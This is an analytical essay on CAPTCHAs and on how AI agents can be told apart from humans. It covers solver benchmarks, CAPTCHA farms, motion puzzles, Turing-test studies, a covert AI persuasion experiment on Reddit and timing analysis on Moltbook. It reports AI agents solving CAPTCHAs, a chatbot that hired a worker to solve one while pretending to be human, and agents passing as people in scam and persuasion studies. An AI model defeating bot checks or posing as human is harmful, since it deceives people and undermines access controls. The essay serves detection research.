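The search engine AltaVista built one of the first CAPTCHAs in 1997, to stop programs from submitting pages to its index. Visitors had to read slightly distorted letters, which commercial text-reading software couldn't do at the time. A 1999 poll on the technology site Slashdot about the best computer science graduate school showed why other sites might need a similar test. Students at MIT and Carnegie Mellon wrote programs to vote for their own schools. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

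*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, gave the term a formal definition. At least a share α of people must each pass the test with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must provide a way to solve a hard problem in artificial intelligence. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and researchers in the field agree that a solution would be difficult to find. Meeting this definition does not prove that no program could ever pass. Von Ahn and colleagues thought such a proof impossible, because they regarded the human brain as a program that passes.

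The test therefore works only while people solve the puzzles more often than programs do. During that time, a site can keep out more programs by setting several puzzles in a row. If people solve each one 90% of the time and a program 10% of the time, two in a row admit 81% of people and 1% of programs. Once programs do as well as people, repetition no longer helps and the site needs a different problem. If someone learns to break a code with a 1024-bit key, cryptographers can switch to a longer key, but a reading puzzle has no equivalent setting.

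Von Ahn and colleagues accepted this because they thought a puzzle would either keep programs out or, if a program solved it, lead to an advance in AI. The puzzle also has to be hard only for the short time a visitor has to answer, so a program written next year can't undo this year's checks.

The original definition of a CAPTCHA also required the code to be public, so an attacker could know everything except the random choices behind each puzzle. The P in CAPTCHA stands for "public". Later systems abandoned this requirement.

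### From words to a score

reCAPTCHA, launched in 2007, put people's reading to use. Each visitor saw two scanned words. The system already knew the first and used it as the test. Text-reading programs had failed on the second, and visitors' answers helped to digitise it. Google bought the company in 2009.

As programs got better at solving CAPTCHAs, new versions became harder for people too. In 2012 a team of hackers showed that a program could solve 99% of reCAPTCHA's audio puzzles, which exist for people who can't see the words. Google replaced the eight-second clips with 30-second ones that were much harder for both programs and people. By 2014 programs could also read distorted text with over 99% accuracy.

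In 2014 Google introduced the "I'm not a robot" checkbox. It had started analysing visitors' behaviour in 2013, and now let low-risk visitors through with a single click. Others had to pick out the pictures in a grid that matched a description. In 2017 an "invisible" version removed the checkbox for low-risk visitors. The latest major version, reCAPTCHA v3, runs in the background and gives the site a score without a puzzle.

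A background score is based on cookies, how the browser renders images, device and network details, and behaviour such as scrolling and typing. *The CAPTCHA That Doesn't Annoy Humans*, a post by Kasada, which sells bot detection, calls even a visible puzzle a "data collection vehicle" and describes the real decision as based on hundreds of signals, including timing and mouse movement.

Suppliers don't publish the weight they give each signal, so how much timing counts is largely secret. A visitor who gets a bad score can't find out whether speed affected it. Puzzles in which the visitor slides a piece into place check the timing of the movement, and Google advises site owners to put its code on every page so that it can study how visitors behave. But there is some evidence that mouse movement has no effect on reCAPTCHA's risk analysis. These systems are not CAPTCHAs by the 2003 definition,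 because their security depends partly on keeping the method secret.

### People against programs

In 2023, when puzzles were still common, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues published the largest comparison of people and programs at solving CAPTCHAs, *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. They had 1,400 online workers solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds that popular sites used, and compared the results with the best published figures for programs.

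| Type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | Not available | 5.3 | 96% |

Programs were more accurate than people wherever the study had figures for both, and they were usually faster. On reCAPTCHA's images, the program took about as long as a person. Because programs now did better than people, requiring several puzzles in a row would have made matters worse. Three reCAPTCHA image puzzles in a row would admit about 53% of people and 61% of programs.

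Two of the human accuracy figures need careful interpretation. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues measured how often people who saw the same puzzle gave the same answer, and average agreement rose from 65% to 85% when the researchers ignored capitalization. The checkbox figures match the share of people who got a checkbox without an image puzzle. Google's system required more evidence from the other 15% to 29%, who hadn't made a mistake. The figures for programs come from separate studies, some years older, so they show what attackers could already do, not how often real attacks succeeded.

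*Dazed & Confused* (2023) studied more than 3,600 people over 13 months as they used reCAPTCHA v2, the version with the checkbox and image grids. It concluded that this version "should be deprecated" and estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA.

General-purpose AI agents have since made specialised solving programs less necessary. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, with each model operating the page itself. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average. The researchers then repeated eight of the puzzle types with a stricter rule, counting a right answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were a valid way to reach it.

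| Model | Right answer | Right answer with valid actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 51% | 11% |

This supports the suppliers' move from answers to behaviour, because the model that was best at solving the puzzles had the largest drop in score. On one task, restoring a scrambled picture, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96.5% to zero. However, Song and colleagues compared the models only with one another, so we can't tell how many people the stricter rule would reject. They also used their own rules, not those of a commercial service.

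These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones are better at operating a screen. In *AI도 '인간 인증' 통과…이제 사람은 어떻게 증명할까*, an article for the Korean news agency Yonhap, 심 (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like tasks, such as keeping to a rhythm and parking a car. 심 also points out that the game isn't a security system and doesn't check for bots in the background.

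*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) states that no existing CAPTCHA can tell computers and humans apart. This is a reasonable description of ordinary picture and text puzzles, but the motion puzzles discussed below are exceptions. Google seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In 2026 it announced that new versions of reCAPTCHA would require visitors to scan a code with their phone. This tests what a visitor owns, and is a step towards the credentials that may replace puzzles.

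### Paying someone else to solve it

Even if no program could solve a CAPTCHA, an attacker could still pay people to solve it. The attacker's program forwards the puzzle to a worker, often in another country, and submits the worker's answer. *Dynamic Cognitive Game CAPTCHA Usability and Detection of Streaming-Based Farming* (Mohamed, Gao and colleagues, 2014) reports a price of about a dollar per thousand puzzles, and some services now charge half that. A ticket tout who needs a thousand accounts can get past all their CAPTCHAs for a dollar or less. In 2023, researchers had a chatbot recruit a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it, and the chatbot pretended to be human.

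In all these cases the CAPTCHA works as intended, since a person did solve it, but it doesn't prove that the same person is using the site.

A time limit makes relaying harder because sending the puzzle to a worker, waiting for the worker to be free and returning the answer all add to the solving time. But people's solving times vary a great deal, and the site has to set a limit that nearly all its real visitors can meet. If the limit is 35 seconds to accommodate slow visitors, a practised worker who solves the puzzle in 10 leaves 25 seconds for the relay. A study of solving services that Mohamed and colleagues cite found that 70% of the answers were correct and arrived within 30 seconds, well inside most sites' limits.

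Tightening the time limit shuts out slower people first. In the 2023 comparison, solving times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. People typing distorted text on phones were slower than those on computers. Participants also took 27% longer on average when the CAPTCHA appeared during account creation than when solving CAPTCHAs was their only task, so a site that based its limit on laboratory times would set it too low for its own customers. People who depend on a screen reader or a switch device are likely to need even more time.

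Truong, Turner and Zou (2011), in *Icaptcha*, proposed splitting the puzzle into several steps, each needing a reply from the visitor before the next appears. Suppose that relaying adds *d* seconds to each step, and that ordinary solving time varies from step to step with a standard deviation of σ. After *k* steps the relay has added *kd* seconds, while the ordinary variation has grown only to σ√*k*, if the steps are independent. The relay therefore stands out by

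√*k* × *d* / σ

standard deviations. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 3, that is half a standard deviation after one step and one and a half after nine. The steps aren't really independent, though. Someone who is slow at the first step will probably be slow at the rest, and so will look more like a relay with every step.

Distant workers have another difficulty with moving games because they see the objects late and click where they used to be. Mohamed and colleagues tested this with 120 online workers and four small games, such as dragging a bone to a dog while the bone and other objects drift about. Some workers played directly, as an ordinary visitor would. Others played through a remote connection to a computer in Alabama, either from within the United States or from abroad, mostly India. Each game ended after 60 seconds.

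| Player | Average time when successful | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visitor | 11 seconds | 3% |
| Relayed, worker abroad | 28 seconds | 27% |
| Relayed, worker in the US | 16 seconds | 10% |

So the time limit alone let through almost three-quarters of the relayed games from abroad. The researchers also trained classifiers on how people played, including how long players continued a mistaken drag before noticing. These accepted at least 95% of ordinary players. Judging from their accuracy figures, they caught between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the foreign workers who finished in time, but only about a third of the American ones. The classifiers detect the lag from relaying, so an attacker can make them less effective by using workers nearby.

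### Puzzles that need motion or quick reactions

AI agents also have a lag, because they typically take a screenshot, send it to a model and wait for a decision before clicking. The screen may change in the meantime. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents on games that keep running while they decide, distinguishes two delays. Response latency is the time from the observation to the model's reply. Action age is the time from the observation until the action takes effect, so it also includes any wait between the reply and the action.

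Action age determines how outdated the agent's view of the game is when it clicks. The objects in the games by Mohamed and colleagues moved at about 48 pixels per second. An agent with an action age of two seconds would click up to 97 pixels from the object's current position, in a game only 360 pixels wide. A person who reacts in a quarter of a second would miss by up to 12 pixels. The agent might still succeed by predicting the movement, although the objects changed direction at random whenever they collided.

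A designer who wants to exploit this gap needs to know whether agents fail because they are slow or because they don't know what to do. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tests this by giving agents the same small games in live, slowed-down and paused versions. If an agent wins the paused game and loses the live one, delay is the likely reason. A CAPTCHA that relied on that difference would work only until models became fast enough, and the fastest models already give short text answers quickly. It would also exclude people with slow reactions.

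Other designs rely on perception instead of speed. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes 27 types of puzzle, some of them animated, that are meant to be quick for people and hard for agents to solve reliably. In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further and hid the answer in the motion of dots in a three-second looping video. A single frame looks more or less random, but when the dots move, people see some of them form a word, a rotating object or a walking figure against a background of other moving dots. The visitor then picks one of six answers.

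The researchers made 600 of these puzzles. Thirty people tried 60 each, and agents running on ten models tried all 600 in a browser. Three of the models also tried them using their built-in computer control. In a control version, the researchers removed only the background dots.

| What the dots show | People | Best agent | Best agent, no background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-character text | 100% | 20% | 100% |
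| Rotating object | 100% | 20% | 75.5% |
| Human movement | 98.8% | 22.5% | 29.5% |

Guessing would score 16.7%. GPT-5.4 with its built-in controls had the best overall result among the agents, at 20.8%, while people scored 99.6%. The control condition shows that the agents could read the words and operate the page, so they struggled mainly to separate the moving figure from the moving background. With human movement, however, the agents mostly failed to recognise it even with nothing in the way. Giving the models ten frames per second directly, without a browser, raised the best score only to 20.9%.

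This gap is much larger than the one ordinary puzzles now offer, and repeating the test would make it useful. Three puzzles in a row would admit about 99% of people like those in the study and 1% of agents like the best one tested. People who can't see the video would need another way to gain access.

It is too early to say that the gap has lasted. Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 but tested models from early 2026 or before. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, which by September had completed the game with rhythm and parking tasks. Those tasks differ from finding a figure among moving dots, so that success doesn't show whether the gap has closed. The study also tested only general-purpose agents, whereas the 2003 definition requires a CAPTCHA to be hard for every current program, including one written specially to analyse motion. The researchers say they don't claim that machines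 will never manage it, but their conclusion calls motion a "robust foundation" for telling people from machines, and distorted text also looked robust in 2003.

### Proving that the responder is a machine

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, needed to keep out people rather than bots. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes its check. After submitting a post or comment, an agent may receive an arithmetic word problem in deliberately garbled text. It has five minutes to answer and is suspended after ten failures.

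This is a weak test of speed, because many people could decipher the text and do a single sum in five minutes. The check mainly makes posting by hand tedious. It may be more effective against simple scripts that can't read the problem.

*aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the challenge contains more information than a person can process in the time allowed. Each challenge is new, so nobody can store the answer in advance, and two agents can test each other. The challenges in *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) contain reports of 591 to 1,090 words, and eight models had median response times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Even at 400 words a minute, the reading speed that Jones and Bergen gave their simulated typists, a person would need about 90 seconds to read the shortest report. A ten-second limit would therefore exclude anyone working unaided, but it would also exclude agents running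 on slow reasoning models.

The weakness is the same as with paid solving, with the roles reversed. A person can give the challenge to a language model, submit its answer and then post whatever they like, or they can let their agent take the test and tell it what to write. In both cases a machine answered, but the test can't show who decided what to post.

Even extremely fast posting doesn't rule out human direction. Lewis found a Moltbook agent that published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, and treats such timing as ruling out a human puppeteer. A person couldn't have typed the comment in that interval, but the agent's owner could have told it what to say an hour earlier.

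## Does a slow, asynchronous exchange hide an AI agent?

A slow exchange hides the clearest sign of a machine, a reply that arrives before anyone could have typed it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only the pace, with the same agent and judges, to test whether a slower exchange makes people worse at telling humans from AI agents.

A few studies come close to testing whether slow replies hide an AI agent. Tan and colleagues assigned delays at random, but their participants knew they were using an AI. Zhou and Hu varied only how a chatbot typed and asked participants how natural and trustworthy it seemed. They call for research in which people don't know whether their partner is human. Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests can't show the effect of delay, because every model had a human-looking delay.

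*AI or Human?* (2025) describes a Turing test in which either a person or a language model controlled a robot, again with a delay added to look human. The 34 participants gave "response too slow" as a reason for their verdict 53 times when the AI was in control and 37 times when a person was. If both controlled the robot equally often, that complaint would raise the probability that an AI was in control from 50% to only 59%.

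The missing experiment would be practical to run. *Dyadic* (2026) presents a platform for conversation research where an AI participant can reply after a fixed or random delay. With about 170 verdicts at each pace, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 65% to 50%. It would need one version in which judges ask the same number of questions at each pace, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the timing, and another in which they have the same total time, so that slower replies also allow fewer questions.

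### Agents in group chats

In a group chat, an agent has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) tested this with Mafia, a party game in which most players try to identify and vote out a secret minority. They ran 21 text-only games with 64 people, who played 2.25 games each on average. Every game had 7 to 12 players, including one AI agent, and the people knew an agent was present.

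The agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. It repeatedly read the chat and chose whether to speak or wait, and its instructions encouraged it to talk more when it had said less than its share. Before sending each message, it waited about as long as a person would take to type it. How much it talked mattered, because the players voted out were most often those who had talked the most.

Eckhaus and colleagues call the chat asynchronous because nobody had to wait for a turn. But a game took only about 15 minutes and everyone was present, so the study shows whether an agent can choose when to speak in a live chat, not whether hours of delay would make an agent harder to detect.

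| Average per player | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in a daytime phase | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Words per message | 4.2 | 10.7 |
| Different words used in a game | 32 | 67 |

The gaps between the agent's messages followed much the same distribution as the players', with slightly less variation. After each game the players tried to identify the agent, and 59.6% of their answers were right. Once they knew which player it was, they rated its timing 3.2 out of 5 and its similarity to a human 2.6 out of 5.

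People could spot the Mafia agent fairly well despite its good timing, although Eckhaus and colleagues conclude that players "struggle to detect the agent". Each player had about seven others to choose from, so a random guess would be right about 15% of the time. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, someone who can pick the agent out of seven players 60% of the time could pick it out of two about 86% of the time. By comparison, judges in the 2025 test by Jones and Bergen picked the person over GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time.

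The content of the agent's messages probably gave it away. Eckhaus and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the agent's messages from the players' by content alone, and its F1 score was 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly with the share of target messages found. However, people wrote 2,347 of the 2,558 messages, so labelling every message human would already score 0.96 at finding human messages. Eckhaus and colleagues don't specify which class the 0.98 refers to or mention testing the classifier on messages it hadn't trained on.

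The simpler figures in the table support the same conclusion. The standard deviation of average message length was 1.9 words for the players and 3.5 for the agent. If both follow bell curves, the agent would have had the longest average messages in about 85% of games. An observer who always accused whoever wrote the longest messages on average would have identified the agent more often than the human players did. The number of messages each participant sent would have been almost no help.

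Two other group studies are harder to interpret. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language-model agents into three-minute chats of four. They report that people identified their companions with 72.1% accuracy, that half of the "human" labels were right (precision), and that people found 65.8% of the humans (recall). If all three figures count individual labels, and humans made up a share *h* of those judged, then the wrong "human" labels equal the right ones, 0.658*h*, and the missed humans add 0.342*h*. The errors therefore total *h*. Since 27.9% of the labels were wrong, *h* is 27.9%, and someone who called everybody an AI would also have scored 72.1%. Di Maio and colleagues suggest an asynchronous version, in which people could contribute at any time, as future work.

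*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied middle-school students who chatted with one another and with AI doubles that imitated them. Each game began with three students and three doubles, so three of a student's five possible choices were AI and a random vote would have been right 60% of the time at the start. In 100-second rounds, students correctly voted for an AI 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second, an improvement that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Each student could easily recognise the double that claimed to be them.

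The students' tactics are more informative than the score. On the second day, they more often tested what the agents couldn't know. One asked what colour the wall was, which anyone in the room could see. Another asked how many people were in the chat, and an agent counted six when only three were human. Neither question depends on a fast reply, although over email a student's double could ask somebody about the wall.

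### Imitating a particular friend

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge has to identify a particular friend, whereas the Mafia players only had to find a machine. The judge chats with two players under false names. One is the friend, who behaves naturally, and the other imitates the friend. The three discuss an invented emergency, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, for up to ten minutes.

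Wellyanto and colleagues first tried the game with ten groups of three people who knew one another. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which is close to chance. They seldom mentioned reply speed as a clue and relied mostly on wording, typing habits and personality.

The researchers then built an AI impersonator of the lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, and drew on ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. It took about 25 seconds to reply, including a deliberate delay. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for an average of six and a half years, played in pairs without knowing that an AI would take part.

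| Who played the author | Who imitated him | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | A friend | The AI in 7 of 10 rounds |
| The author | The AI | The author in 13 of 20 rounds |

Neither result differs reliably from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues stress. The study was also too small to show that the AI was indistinguishable from the author. Even if judges could pick the author 75% of the time, a 20-round study would fail to detect this nearly four times in ten.

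These choices also don't measure whether judges could tell a human from an AI, because a judge could reject the AI as a poor imitation of the friend and still think it was a person. After the games, the researchers asked participants whether any player might have been an AI, and six of the 20 said they had suspected it. The question itself may have prompted some of these answers. The researchers didn't ask people who had played only with humans, so the false positive rate is unknown.

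None of the six mentioned reply times. The AI's typical delay looked ordinary, but it was nearly constant, while people took 35 seconds on average, with a median of 26 and some much longer waits. The AI sent about 14 messages per game when it played the author, which gives a judge little chance to notice the lack of variation without timing the replies. In the head-to-head rounds, the author was answering two chats at once, which may have slowed him and made his timing a worse guide.

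Waiting longer before each reply would not have hidden what participants noticed in the AI's messages. The AI overused the emojis of the man it was imitating and repeated one of his greetings. One message answered everything at once, like a closing summary. When a friend insulted it, it didn't push back the way the man would have. One judge recognised the real author because he mentioned a bachelor party in New Orleans that they had both attended. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't mention the party.

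### Reading the conversation afterwards

Many people encounter agents only by reading their conversations with someone else, on a forum or in a group chat. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation with a "displaced" Turing test. The study used 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, half with human witnesses and half with AI. Each of 109 students read 50 transcripts and judged whether each witness was human.

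The readers were right 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing, while the people who had held the same conversations live were right 64.8% of the time. Readers judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time, but the real people only 58% of the time. They still recognised ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 85% of the time.

Rathi and colleagues also ran an "inverted" test in which language models judged the transcripts. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, because both tended to mistake people for machines and machines for people. Giving GPT-4 the transcripts one after another in a single session, without telling it the answers, raised its accuracy to 58%. The most accurate method, at 69%, was a statistical test of how predictable the witness's wording was. Even 69% is too low to justify accusing anyone, and these models are several generations old.

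The displaced test gives judges no reply times and no chance to ask their own questions. An asynchronous exchange such as email also limits both, but to a lesser extent.

| Judge | Reply times | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator in a live test | To the second | Several in a few minutes, each based on the last answer |
| Reader of a transcript | None | Only those somebody else asked |
| Email correspondent | Minutes to days, with many innocent explanations | Any, but slowly |

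The 16-point gap between readers and interrogators therefore doesn't measure how much worse judges do over email. It doesn't cleanly measure the effect of displacement either, because the live judges came from social media and the readers were psychology students. Reading 50 transcripts for course credit may also have encouraged quick decisions.

Readers' lack of timing cues probably explains little of the gap. The AI witnesses in those games already had a simulated typing delay, and the live judges who mentioned slow replies did so about equally often for people and programs. Readers' inability to ask their own questions is a more plausible cause. A live judge can follow up a suspicion at once, while a reader has only the judge's questions, which may have tested a different suspicion.

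Readers were less accurate on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the short transcripts contained the best clues, because live judges ended a game early when they had found something decisive.

People who read a conversation afterwards can still judge it well. Two of the researchers in the middle-school study read the full transcripts and agreed on verdicts that were about 92% accurate on both days, better than the students had managed live. They had no time limit and knew the agents well. A slow exchange gives the judge some of the same advantages, because the recipient of a doubtful email can reread the whole thread, check its facts or show it to a colleague before answering.

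A slow channel doesn't stop a determined judge from asking questions. If each question has a 10% chance of exposing the agent, ten questions have a 65% chance, whether they take five minutes or a week. But most people won't send ten test questions by email, and some ask fewer as soon as replies slow down. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, where the longest delay was 20 seconds, 9% of participants said they changed how they wrote prompts because of the wait, for example by combining several requests into one. An agent can answer the easy part of a combined question and skip the rest, and a judge who has waited a day may not follow up.

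### A week of texting

All the judges so far, apart from the friends in the Personal Imitation Game, knew that an AI might be present. Schumacher and colleagues point out that this makes people more suspicious than they are online, where they normally assume they are dealing with a person.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied people who had no such warning. The researchers were investigating scams in which criminals build trust by text for weeks before proposing a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that took minutes to reply and went offline overnight.

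The volunteers trusted the agent more than the human partner, and most sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46% installed the agent's app, and 18% installed the person's. The two partners recommended different apps, which may explain some of the difference. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the comparison provides little evidence about experienced scammers.

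Some volunteers briefly wondered whether the agent was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. It once forgot a volunteer's name and once introduced itself a second time, and people accepted its apology for being forgetful. This is the best evidence that an agent can pass as a person for days in a slow exchange, although the sample was small and there was no fast version of the agent to compare it with.

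Then the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked the volunteers which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew the answer all along. Hindsight could explain why old oddities suddenly seemed obvious, but not how the volunteers picked the right partner, since they had been told only that one of them was an AI. If all 22 had guessed, the chance of 20 or more being right would have been less than 1 in 10,000. The week's conversations must have contained good evidence that the volunteers hadn't used until they were asked.

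So an agent's chance of exposure has two parts. If a share *s* of people become suspicious enough to check, and a share *d* of those identify the agent, the share who catch it is

*s* × *d*.

In this study *d* was about 91%, helped by the fact that participants could compare the agent with a human partner. If only one person in ten had checked (*s* = 10%), 9% would have caught the agent, and even perfect judgment would have raised that only to 10%. Turing tests measure *d* with *s* fixed at 100%, because everyone is told to look.

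Pace may matter mainly through its effect on *s*. An instant, page-long answer makes people suspicious even when they aren't looking for an agent, as happened with the customers who mistook fast human staff for a chatbot. A reply after ten minutes doesn't raise that suspicion. If this is right, a slow channel hides an agent much better from people who aren't looking for one than from people who are. The studies fit this explanation, but none tested it.

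### Undisclosed comments on Reddit

The largest field test on unsuspecting people took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments there without telling anyone. They posted 1,783 comments in total, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

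According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote several candidate replies to a post and another model picked the best. A researcher reviewed every comment before the account posted it, so the accounts were only partly automatic. Each comment appeared after a random wait of 10 minutes to three hours, which is normal on a forum and long enough for a person to type a few paragraphs.

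People who post can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned one, depending on the version, compared with 3% of ordinary comments. These figures cover 478 of the 1,061 posts the team answered, because it excluded posts that were later deleted.

The team reports that users "never raised concerns" that an AI had written the comments. This shows that open accusations were rare or absent on a forum with almost four million members. But nobody asked users whether they suspected an AI, and readers with doubts could have scrolled past without mentioning them, so we don't know how many would have recognised the comments if asked. We also don't know whether the wait helped hide the AI, because the team didn't post any comments instantly for comparison.

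The ethical dispute began when the team told the forum's moderators about the study afterwards. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces part of the announcement in which the moderators called it an "unauthorized experiment". The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the people in it had not consented. In one version, a model inferred each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts to tailor its argument to them. According to the news site iAfrica, the team falsely told the models that users had given informed consent and donated their data.

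The moderators complained to the university. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal action. The researchers, who had left their names off the draft, abandoned the study.

Studies of unsuspecting people require some deception, because people who are warned about an AI start looking for one. Gressel and colleagues also deceived their volunteers, and about something more personal, but the volunteers had agreed to join a study and have their messages recorded. The researchers screened them for distress, checked the chats twice a day, told them the truth at the end and let them delete their data. Researchers could vary an agent's pace in a similar experiment, by recruiting people for a study of online conversation and asking them who they thought was an AI before revealing the answer.

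## Can an account's rhythm over days or weeks give it away?

The Zurich team's random waits made each Reddit comment look ordinary on its own, but Reddit could see when every account had posted over the four months. A slow channel limits what one reply reveals, but timestamps still accumulate, and a long record can contain patterns that no single delay does. An account may post at nearly equal intervals, stay active day and night, send messages faster than anyone could type, or act at the same times as other accounts.

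Researchers looked for such patterns well before language models. Chu and colleagues, for example, built a Twitter classifier that treated regular gaps between tweets as a sign of automation. Varol and colleagues later estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Bots' posts resembled people's in many superficial ways. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, this led platforms to invest in detecting behaviour instead of content.

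Li points out that this research was about whether an account was a person or a bot. Every account on Moltbook was nominally a bot, so the question there was which agents people were directing.

### Measuring regularity

Li's measure was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

CV = σ / μ.

Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours between posts. The mean is four hours and the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.16. Another account leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.7 and 7 hours. Its mean is also four hours, but its standard deviation is about 4.8 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.2. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean lets us compare an account that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

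If an account posts purely at random, meaning it is equally likely to post at any moment however recently it last did, its coefficient over a long record is 1. A lower coefficient means the posts are more evenly spaced than chance would make them, and a higher one means they come in clusters separated by long silences.

### The Moltbook timing study

Li collected 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents during Moltbook's first fourteen days, in January and February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that woke them to visit the site at intervals of four hours or more, on a schedule called the heartbeat. Each time, an agent read the site, decided whether to post or comment, and went dormant again.

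Li reasoned that a person telling an agent to post would break this rhythm. Li calculated the coefficient from posts alone, because agents could also reply immediately when another account mentioned them, and excluded the 82% of agents with fewer than five posts. Of the remaining 9,838 agents, Li classed the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with one above 1.0 as human-influenced. The median was 1.08, close to the figure for random posting.

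The labels mattered because Moltbook had become famous for posts in which agents seemed to claim consciousness or start a religion. Li traced six such themes to the first account to raise each one. Three of these accounts had coefficients above 1, and none was clearly autonomous. Li concluded that people had probably staged most of what news coverage treated as spontaneous machine behaviour.

Five posts, the minimum for a label, provide only four gaps. With so few, an account posting at random would score below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation Li used. Some of the "autonomous" accounts may therefore have looked regular by chance. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, accounts that had seemed regular proved less so, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points.

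### Why an unattended agent can look irregular

Waking on a schedule isn't the same as posting on one. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before, the coefficient of variation is

√(1 − *p*).

The agent would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. An agent that posts on half of its visits would score 0.71 and fall into Li's ambiguous range, even though nobody had interfered with it.

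Interruptions have a larger effect. The table gives the coefficient for several imaginary agents that nobody is prompting.

| What the agent does | Coefficient | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every four hours and posts half the time | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every four hours for nine days in all, with one 44-hour interruption | 1.1 | Human-influenced |
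| Posts every four hours for two days, then every half-hour for five | 1.1 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every half-hour, on a laptop that is on for eight hours a day | 2.6 | Human-influenced |

The schedule change in the fourth row really happened. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) shows from archived copies of Moltbook's instructions that the site changed the interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days. An agent that obeyed both versions could therefore look as if a person had been prompting it.

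Agents whose operation is known can also run irregularly. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reports on agents that its researchers ran on Moltbook, scheduled every 20 minutes for a week. Each agent completed about 400 of a possible 504 sessions. To keep the agents running, the researchers manually restarted sessions that had hit technical limits, sometimes more or less often than scheduled.

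Lewis lists other innocent reasons for an agent to act off schedule, such as a reply to a mention, a retry after the site limits its requests, or an owner who has run out of paid usage. Lewis accepts that regularity can settle whether an account is automated but treats irregularity only as weak evidence of a person. That seems right. An agent with a deliberately random schedule would have a coefficient of about 1, so chance would determine whether it was put in the ambiguous or the human-influenced group. The opposite mistake is also possible. If someone told an agent what to post every day at lunchtime, the account would have a very low coefficient, and Li acknowledges that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts.

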